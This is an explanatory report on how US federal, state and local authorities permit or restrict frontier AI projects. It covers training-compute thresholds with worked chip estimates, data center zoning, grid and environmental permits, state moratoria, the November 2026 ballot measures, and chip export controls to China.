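# How legislatures and executives regulate or permit large AI development projects

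## What a large AI project is and where governments can act on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. To make one, a company installs tens of thousands of specialized chips or more in a data center that may draw as much electricity as a city, then runs them for weeks or months on a single calculation. Few companies work at this scale, and most of them are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

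Governments can allow, shape, delay or stop a large AI project, largely by using powers that lawmakers created for other purposes. County boards rule on land use for any kind of building, and the US Commerce Department licenses exports of sensitive goods, including advanced chips. But no US federal statute requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Which officials can act therefore depends on how far along the project is and how much of it outsiders can see.

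### From chips to users

A large AI project starts with chips. A developer buys them, most often from Nvidia, or rents time on chips that another company owns. Even some of the largest developers work mainly on rented capacity, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's records list Oracle as the owner of the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, that OpenAI uses, and Amazon as the owner of the New Carlisle site in Indiana that serves Anthropic. An official who wants to reach a developer may therefore have to go through the owner of the site, and some owners have several customers.

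Building and powering the site takes longest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but the wait for electricity can be longer than the construction. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*, an Italian report on a forecast by the rating agency Moody's, says a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten in some European hubs. Several American projects therefore plan their own power plants, often gas turbines, which gives air-quality regulators a role as well.

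Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, compared with an average of about 800 megawatts for the whole city of San Diego. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Buildings this large can't be hidden, and the satellite images that accompany Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* clearly show the rows of cooling equipment around the halls at Abilene.

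Training is much harder to observe. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a model as a very large set of numbers in a fixed arrangement, which training adjusts by exposing the model to data. The resulting numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. A data center looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Epoch AI's analysts, who monitor these sites, acknowledge that they often do not know for sure who is using the computers inside.

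Once training ends, and sometimes before, the company uses the model internally to write code, test other models and help with research on the next one. A law whose duties apply on deployment can miss this internal use, because deployment means making a model available to people outside the company. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the safety of frontier models, defines "deploy" to cover only third parties, and excludes those who receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Drafters who want to cover internal use have to name it separately, as this bill does in several places.

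How a company releases a model matters to a regulator because it determines whether the model can be withdrawn. A company that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can withdraw the model within hours, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies.

Foreign users can reach an American model through the same internet service, download published weights, or rent chips in a third country and train their own model. Officials long treated export control as a matter of physical shipments, but chip rental has led them to look beyond shipments. Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required exporters to get a license for some deliveries to foreign data centers that provide a large amount of computing to firms based in China and some other countries, as Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

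### The scale of investment

Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). They spent $413 billion in 2025 and $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz. Most of the money goes to AI. Together with Oracle, they spent $230.4 billion in the latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Epoch AI estimates that a single site typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware.

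Moody's expects the five companies and CoreWeave, a firm that rents out AI computing, to pass $1 trillion in 2027, Key4biz reports. By mid-2026 the five had also taken on about $2.8 trillion in commitments that are mostly not counted in the usual measure of their debt, including about $1 trillion in data center leases that had not yet begun. Because of these contracts, halting a site hurts lenders, landlords and power suppliers as well as the developer, and all of them have reason to object. But companies that spend more than they earn also care about tax breaks and fast permits, and officials can ask for something in return.

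### What an executive can do alone

Under the Constitution and existing statutes, a president can act alone to tighten or loosen chip export controls, change what federal agencies buy, have agencies test models, and send government lawyers to court. The president needs legislation from Congress to make companies obtain approval before training models, fine them for poor safety practices, change a tax, or override a state's law.

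In the United States, a statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats for the Democrats, who take over Congress in January 2027. That is well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto by President Donald Trump.

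Congress usually leaves the details to an agency, which publishes a draft rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule with the force of law. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write several sets of rules in this way. A court can strike down a rule that goes beyond what the statute authorizes.

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it needs no vote. Such orders govern officials and usually affect private individuals "only indirectly", according to a congressional staff study quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2001). When the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952, it ruled that the power behind an order must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, according to the National Constitution Center's summary.

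A US president can use an executive order to track frontier AI training, but a later president can revoke it. President Joe Biden made the first American attempt in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply in emergencies. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the requirement. Such reversals are common. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces a single policy that new presidents overturned in 1993, 2001 and 2009.

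A licensing rule bars a company from an activity until an authority approves it, whereas companies may normally do anything the law doesn't forbid. Chip exports already work this way, under a statute that lets the executive change the terms without a new vote. The Commerce Department can tell a single company, in what officials call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a license. Export powers also cover models, and in June 2026 an export-control order took two models offline.

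An emergency order is a time-limited command to suspend or restrict a model because of an urgent danger. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue such orders covering a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Until Congress passes such a bill, officials who want to stop a model in the United States must rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes.

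Governments can also use taxes and grants, which are gentler instruments. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would make data centers' tax benefits depend on efficiency and sustainability standards, according to Crowell & Moring. Congress controls taxes and budgets, but the executive has some discretion over grants, which Trump has used against the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have preempted state laws, meaning that federal law would have displaced them, and a president cannot do that by order alone. So in December 2025 Executive Order 14365 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for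 One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Officials can also ask companies for voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that consists largely of voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A president can get such a promise much faster than a statute, but no court will enforce it. Government pressure can still make voluntary measures binding in practice. Executive Order 14409 set up a government review of certain frontier models before release, and if companies wait for the result even though no law requires them to, the review becomes de facto licensing.

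### Counting the operations in a training run

A law aimed at frontier models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are built. Legislators have mostly chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler favor it as a first filter because a company can estimate it before training starts and an outsider, such as a cloud provider, can check it. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk that may become less reliable over time, since better methods let developers achieve the same capability with fewer operations.

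The standard estimate is short:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter when the model processes a token, a multiplication and an addition, and roughly four more when the training program works out how to correct each parameter. Take a model with 10^12 active parameters, a trillion, and 2 × 10^13 tokens of text:

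C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters and activates 13 billion of them per token. *UberWeb* (2026) lists it at 1.3 × 10^24 operations for 17 trillion tokens. Entering all 400 billion parameters would give about 4 × 10^25, roughly thirty times too many.

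The number of chips follows from a second formula, which the European Commission (2025) includes in its guidelines for developers. Compute equals the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times the share of that peak they achieve. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, close enough to 10^15. At 40% utilization each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and 100 days contain 8.64 × 10^6 seconds:

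1.2 × 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 35,000 chips

Forty percent utilization is realistic for a well-run cluster but not guaranteed. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3.1 model, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives only 21% for steady pretraining on a newer Nvidia chip. The newer chip's peak speed is more than twice as high, so even at 21% the example would need only about 29,000 of them.

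The run uses an estimated 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is twelve times the European Union AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but only 20% above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26. The European Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. With that margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^26, so a developer close to the American threshold might in good faith report a figure on either side of it.

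Thirty-five thousand chips is no longer a large number. The largest site that Epoch AI had observed by May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s. If Meta gave the whole site to this run at the same utilization, the run would cross 10^25 in about nine hours and finish in under five days. Companies usually divide a site among many jobs, so this is an extreme case, but it suggests how little time officials might have if they first heard of a run on the day it began. More models are also crossing the thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) dates the first known model above 10^26 to February 2025 and projects around 30 by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80.

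### Levers at each stage

The table covers the United States and leaves out voluntary promises. Its speeds are rough orders of magnitude. The last column describes only the legal act, so it does not reflect lasting losses, such as the year of construction a developer may lose before a court or a new council lifts a ban. Export licenses do not restrict an American company buying chips for a domestic site.

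| Stage | Lever | Who holds it | How fast it acts | How easily reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining chips | Export license, for chips that leave the country | Commerce Department, under statute | At once by letter to one company; months for a general rule | Easily; the department can grant the license or change the rule |
| Building and powering | Zoning, air and grid approvals; local moratoria | Mostly local and state bodies, some federal agencies | Months to years | Fairly easily; the same body or the voters can decide again |
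| Building and powering | Conditions on tax benefits | Congress and state legislatures | Months to years | With difficulty; it takes another statute |
| Training | Reporting and safety duties above a compute threshold | Legislatures, then agencies that write the rules | A year or more | With difficulty, though agencies can amend their own rules |
| Internal use | Emergency order, as the FRONTIER Act proposes | Secretary of Commerce, if Congress passes the bill | Days, once the power exists | Easily; the order is temporary |
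| Release | Government review under Executive Order 14409 | President and federal agencies | Quick to set up; each model then waits for its review | Easily; a later president can revoke the order |
| Access from abroad | Export license for a model, or for chips in overseas data centers | Commerce Department, under statute | At once by letter; months for a general rule | Easily for a hosted model; published weights stay out |

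## Permission to build: land, electricity and planning rules for data centers

The data center needs more permissions than any other part of an AI project, and most of the officials who grant them work for a town, county or state. They rule on land, air, water and electricity, and few have any duty to consider AI itself.

### The approvals for one site

A developer who wants to build a 300-megawatt data center on farmland at the edge of a small American city first asks the city council or county board to rezone the land for industrial use. The council or board can refuse, and in some places voters make the final decision. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta 2026), published by Ballotpedia, reports that voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four rezonings in November 2026 that would have allowed data centers on residential land. Some developers withdraw before a decision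 is made. Smartland Energy dropped its zoning request for a $900 million center in Upper Sandusky, Ohio, after residents packed the public meetings, according to Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*.

The developer also needs environmental permits from the state. In Texas, the Commission on Environmental Quality issues them for air pollution and for stormwater running off construction sites, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The air permit matters most for a site with its own gas turbines. A developer that wants to pump groundwater or draw on a river may also need a water permit, while one that buys water from the city depends on the local utility. A state agency normally has to approve an application that meets the written standards, so a governor who wants to stop construction has to tell the agency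 to stop processing applications.

Electricity is usually the hardest part of getting permission to build. The developer applies to the local utility, and the grid operator studies whether the lines and power plants can carry the new load. The operator seldom refuses outright, but it can make the developer wait for upgrades. Texas tightened its terms in 2025 with Senate Bill 6, which requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and accept disconnection in an emergency (Kern, 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project*). They must also disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state.

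Companies have requested 474 gigawatts from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, although demand there has never gone much above 90 gigawatts. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September 2026, it put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Many of the excluded projects may have existed only as applications.

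A project needs a federal environmental review only if it requires something from a federal agency, such as land, money or a permit to fill a wetland. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 then requires the agency to study the environmental effects before it decides. The agency can refuse the request, and opponents can sue over a poor study. Major reviews take more than four years on average, according to White House economists cited in EC&M's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Bill to Accelerate Energy Infrastructure Development*. Many data centers on private land don't need a review, but the power lines and pipelines that serve them often do.

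Tax exemptions are negotiated separately from permission to build. A state legislature or city council that refuses one makes the site more expensive but does not forbid construction. Tax breaks for data centers now cost Texas more than $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Illinois exempts only sites that create a minimum number of jobs, meet efficiency standards and pay an electricity rate that covers any extra cost to other customers (Bernard, 2025, *Through 300+ Bills, US Lawmakers Juggle Data Center Priorities*).

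The public benefits of data centers are often disputed. Oracle representatives have said the Stargate site in Abilene will provide 1,000 long-term jobs and the city will collect about $30 million a year even after a tax abatement. Kern notes that the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100.

### Federal measures that speed building

Executive Order 14318, which Trump signed in July 2025, covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, along with the power lines and plants that serve them. It told agencies to identify types of projects that could skip a full environmental review. It also told them to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself make a review necessary. The order binds only federal agencies, so it cannot require county boards to act faster.

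Trump's order also directed the Interior, Energy and Defense Departments to make federal land available. It revoked an order Biden had issued six months earlier, which offered federal sites on stricter conditions. The Energy Department had already been reviewing its own property, and in July 2025 it chose Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. A developer on such land can largely avoid a rezoning fight but still has to find electricity.

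The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) shares authority over electricity with the states. FERC regulates transmission between states, while the states regulate sales to individual customers. A large data center is a single customer that can strain a whole region's grid, so both FERC and the states have a claim to set the terms for connecting it. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to write a national rule for connecting such customers.

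The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) opened six regional cases on June 18, 2026, one for each grid operator under its authority, according to Holland & Knight's *FERC Advances New Oversight Framework For Large Loads And Co-Located Generation* (2026). It provisionally found the operators' rules unreasonable and told each operator to defend its rules or propose better ones. The orders cover new customers that need at least 50 megawatts at a single site and connect to high-voltage lines, according to National Law Review's *FERC Show Cause Orders on Large Load Interconnection* (2026). They don't apply to ERCOT, the Texas operator, whose grid is mostly separate from those of other states. Sorg and Paullin judge in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules on Data Centers* (2026) that FERC did less than the administration wanted.

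In October 2026 FERC rejected most of a plan by PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, to curtail power to large customers that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC rejected it because it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. FERC has gone further on data centers beside power plants, requiring PJM to offer new kinds of service to customers there who agree to limit what they draw from the grid, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

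FERC has also ordered NERC, the electricity industry's reliability body, to file reliability standards for data centers by December 31, 2026, according to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026). The order followed several disturbances in which data centers caused or worsened grid instability. The same deadline applies to rules requiring data center operators to register.

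### The pledge on electricity bills

Building data centers faster tends to raise the question of who pays for the new power lines and plants. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to cover the cost of the power they use. According to TechRadar, the pledge was voluntary and did not make clear exactly what the companies would pay for.

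Some members of Congress want to make the pledge binding. According to PYMNTS, a House committee in July approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would require states to consider making large customers pay the full cost of the generation and transmission they need, though states could decline to do so. Meanwhile, state utility commissions have approved special electricity rates for data centers, which Latitude Media describes as essentially binding versions of the pledge. Households worried about their bills have more to gain from these rates than from the pledge, because utilities can enforce the rates.

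### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

Congress has passed a law to speed up permitting, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). The Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the bill on November 9, 2026, and passed it 62 to 33 on November 19. Fourteen Democrats and one independent joined most Republicans, according to WXXI News' *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns* (2026). The House passed it 249 to 176 on December 1, and Trump signed it on December 3, according to CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026). Just after the election, the investment firm TD Cowen had put the chance of passage at 25%, according to The Standard's *US Congress gets first post-'Blue Wave' crack at data centers*.

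BAAJA sets a two-year timeline for major environmental reviews and gives opponents 150 days to file many kinds of lawsuit against a federal approval, according to a Congressional Research Service summary described in Down To Earth's *US House passes bill to fast-track energy projects, limit environmental scrutiny* (2026). It exempts federal loans and loan guarantees from environmental review, which gives part of the July 2025 order a firmer legal basis. It also gives FERC the power to authorize certain interstate transmission lines.

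A provision on "project certainty" makes it harder for courts and future administrations to change a project after approval, even if they think the project is illegal. It can protect projects from presidents who oppose them, such as a wind farm under Trump or a gas plant under his successor. Hannah Safford of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group that backs the law, calls it "agnostic about what gets built" in WBJB's *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk* (2026).

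BAAJA also directs FERC to make data centers that need more than 20 megawatts pay a larger share of grid costs, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). Other customers are to get some protection if a project fails and leaves a power line half-used. Democratic Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write BAAJA, presented this as a quick result for voters angry about their electricity bills. The environmentalist Bill McKibben thought it "highly ironic" that Congress might respond to an election shaped by that anger by making data centers easier to build. Both descriptions are fair, because the law charges data centers more and also speeds up the infrastructure they need.

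How much faster construction will go is uncertain. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the number of federal permitting staff has fallen by 20% to 30% since the start of 2025, and deadlines are of limited use if agencies lack the staff to meet them. BAAJA probably matters more for power lines and gas plants than for data centers on private land, which often need no federal permit. A quicker federal decision also doesn't help a developer whose town has refused to rezone the site.

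### State moratoria

While the federal government was trying to speed construction, several states moved to pause it. According to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026), 14 state legislatures had bills to restrict new data centers by July 2026, though municipalities had enacted most of the limits in force. New York then became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium, and it did so by executive order.

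| State | Measure | Smallest site affected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | Bill, April 2026 | 20 megawatts | The governor vetoed it |
| New York | Bill, June 2026 | 20 megawatts | The legislature had not sent it to the governor by mid-July |
| New York | Executive order, July 14 | 50 megawatts | One-year halt to new permits |
| Texas | Pause on grid connections, August 3 | 75 megawatts | No public sign of an end by November 28 |
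| Texas | Pause on environmental permits, September 21 | No published minimum | Ended by November 16 |

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a moratorium on data centers. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, said a moratorium was appropriate in principle but vetoed the bill because it made no exception for a project in Jay, a town that had lost its mill. The project would bring 800 temporary and 100 permanent jobs, according to Mother Jones' *Why Maine's governor killed an pioneering data center moratorium* (2026). Mills promised instead to set up a council to study data centers.

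New York's legislature passed a one-year data center moratorium on June 4 as part of a larger bill (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). Before the bill reached her, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency on July 14 to issue no discretionary permits for large data centers until it finalizes common standards (Reuters, 2026, *New York becomes the first state to impose data center moratorium*). Applications that the agency had already declared complete can go ahead.

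A pause on data center approvals may have little effect, as Texas shows. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who had courted the industry, told regulators on August 3 to audit every data center seeking a grid connection. ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving connections for large data centers the same day. About 300 projects faced possible delay, but the directive didn't affect many others, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). Sites with their own gas turbines didn't need a grid connection.

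In September Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits, which would have covered those turbines. But the environmental commission's automated filing system kept approving some construction permits until outside groups noticed. The commission then suspended those permits and shut the system down. It resumed normal work by November 16, before ERCOT had published its audit, and SpaceX was an early beneficiary, receiving an air permit for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

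By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium and takes office on January 19, 2027. She was one of six winning candidates for governor who backed moratoria, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union. Other governors may soon have to decide whether they can act alone, as Hochul did, or need their legislatures.

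A national moratorium is much less likely. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one in March 2026, and Sanders later proposed a separate bill to pause the development of advanced AI. In July the top Democrat on the House committee that handles energy unexpectedly called for a data center moratorium too. But Trump could veto such a bill, and he has argued that China will gladly take any data center Americans don't want.

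### The ballot measures of November 2026

Voters in ten states decided local measures on data centers on November 3. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, published the next day, counted about 45 measures. It reported that 33 restrictive ones had passed, six more contests were leaning the same way, and five localities had posted no results. The figures came from Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which sorts every result into "restrict" or "allow". The tracker counts a vote against a developer's rezoning as "restrict", so the 33 probably included some defeats of pro-building measures as well as new limits.

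Ballotpedia's later, complete count is 41 measures, and voters took the restrictive side in 40. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for large developments. Other outlets published totals of 44 and 47, presumably because they defined data center measures differently.

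The 40 votes produced five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Nine of the votes were only advisory. Many of the bans apply only above 25 megawatts, so they allow a hospital's or a bank's computers but block any site of the size AI developers want. One Kansas community adopted a ten-year ban on centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can lift it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

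Residents' petitions had put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot by a September count, according to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026). No state held a statewide vote. A proposed amendment to Ohio's constitution would have banned data centers above 25 megawatts, but its backers did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July and now aim for November 2027.

In Ohio, data centers that already have approval or are under construction should largely proceed as planned, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). In many states, an owner with final approval can build under the old rules even if voters change them, a protection lawyers call vested rights.

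### What voters object to

As Ballotpedia describes them, measures on data centers deal with electricity, land, water and money. None limits training compute or treats a frontier model differently from other software. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. People sometimes mistake opposition to data centers for opposition to AI, and exit polls that asked about both at once add to the confusion.

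Interviews and polls have found mostly similar objections to data centers. WVXU's reporter found that Ohio voters worried most about electricity bills, then about noise, pollution, water and officials who would not discuss the projects openly. Slade and colleagues report that in a March Gallup poll, 70% of Americans disapproved of data centers and 72% cited environmental or quality-of-life concerns. An August survey for the news site Heatmap found that 75% of respondents opposed data centers in their own communities.

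Some voters surely object to both the building and the technology. Crowell & Moring report that William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after campaigning against local data centers and for a pause on AI development. But the distinction matters for policy because a developer could satisfy many opponents by paying for its own power, recycling its water and muffling its fans, without changing its models. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) suggests that projects that fund their own infrastructure may be well placed to do this. These measures would not address fears about the technology itself.

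### Whether refusals restrain AI or move it

Opponents have stopped individual projects. In Sunbury, Ohio, 79% of voters approved a ban on large sites, which blocked a $2 billion data center that Amazon had planned. Local opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects in the two years to mid-2025, according to the Atlantic Council's *To avoid an AI data-center bubble, Washington must change how it works with US states*. Delayed projects may still open, and the total is modest compared with the $413 billion that the four biggest spenders put into capital projects in 2025 alone.

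The evidence on relocation is weaker. After Hochul's order, the data center operator Digital Realty told Reuters that investment would probably leave New York. Sid Jha, who runs the climate-risk firm Arbol, predicted that data centers would "just move to the states with more favorable regulations", as Higgins reports in *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*. Daniel Castro, of a think tank that opposes the moratorium, warned that they might go abroad. These are forecasts, some from people with an interest in the outcome, rather than examples of projects that moved because of the order. They are plausible because a company can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity.

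Developers could also leave New York easily. Its grid operator had about 12 gigawatts of large projects waiting in May, while Texas had hundreds of gigawatts, even if many of those projects were speculative. A lasting halt in Texas would be a stronger test, especially if Ohio and Virginia joined it and left developers with fewer places to go. Ohio's incoming governor, Amy Acton, supports a statewide moratorium. The board of Loudoun County, in Virginia's main data center cluster, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD.

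Developers can also change the design instead of the location. Chevron is building an off-grid power plant for a Microsoft data center in Texas, according to Kern. A pause on grid connections therefore pushes companies towards private gas turbines, which cause the noise and air pollution that many residents object to.

Bans on new construction and pauses on permits have little effect on the models that companies are training now, because they leave existing data centers in place. The example run in the previous section needed about 35,000 H100 chips. Each chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the run needed about 50 megawatts. The six buildings that Oracle had delivered at Abilene by September 2026 provide 618 megawatts, enough for about a dozen such runs at once.

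Owners of existing data centers may profit when new ones are harder to build. Early market commentary suggests that sites with approvals and power are already gaining value for this reason, according to *National Law Review*. Local bans could therefore help the largest developers, which already have capacity or can pay more for it, at the expense of smaller rivals.

The effect on later models could be larger. Amazon did not plan to start work in Sunbury until 2028, so much of the capacity that voters rejected in November 2026 might not have opened until near the end of the decade. If enough states refuse, developers will have to pay more, wait longer or build abroad, and the growth of training compute could slow. But a megawatt limit applies to dangerous and ordinary training runs alike, and it gives officials no authority over how a company uses the computers it already has.

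## Control of chips and rented computing power

Export controls let the federal government decide which foreign companies can buy the chips that a frontier model needs, or rent time on them. They mainly affect projects in China.

### Why officials control chips

Advanced chips are harder to copy than data or algorithms. Two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design most of the AI chips that outside customers can buy, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the finest circuits. A rule that binds these few companies therefore affects most of the world's supply.

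Officials can also count chips, and a frontier project needs many of them. The example run in the first section needed about 35,000 H100s, so a smuggler moving a few hundred at a time would need more than a hundred shipments to supply it.

US rules rate each chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

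TPP ≈ 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has more memory but about the same TPP.

### From application to shipment

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to a Chinese buyer applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Part 750*, the regulation on processing applications, gives officials nine days to check the paperwork and pass it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If one of them misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.

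When the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that loses can appeal to a higher committee, then to a board under the Commerce Secretary, and finally to the president. An application should be resolved or reach the president within 90 days, not counting time BIS spends waiting for answers from the applicant or investigating the buyer. BIS can revoke a license without notice.

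Whether a chip sale is approved depends largely on the standard reviewers apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the sale unless the applicant overcomes a strong bias against it, while under case-by-case review they weigh each sale on its merits. The executive can open or close a market by switching between these standards, without changing the list of controlled chips.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the H200 approvals

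The United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in October 2022. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended licensing worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to wartime rationing. Close allies had almost unrestricted access, while China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes had none. Dozens of countries in between, including India, Israel and Poland, faced national caps. Small orders were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year per customer, or about 1,700 H100 chips, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

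The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS did not formally repeal it until November 2026. The older restrictions on China remained, but the announcement left doubt about whether they covered sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. About a year later, BIS said it would require licenses for those sales too, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. BIS did not tell data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

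On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and AMD its similar MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15 by moving chips below 21,000 TPP from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It attached several conditions:

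- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to US customers.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

BIS loosened the controls without first asking for public comments. It could do so because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual procedure. The exemption also lets officials tighten controls quickly.

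By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for Chinese buyers out of 3.4 million requested, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). If all the approved chips matched the H200, together they would have more computing power than Meta's Prometheus site. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, which was already on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, and 75,000 for Alibaba, which joined the list in June.

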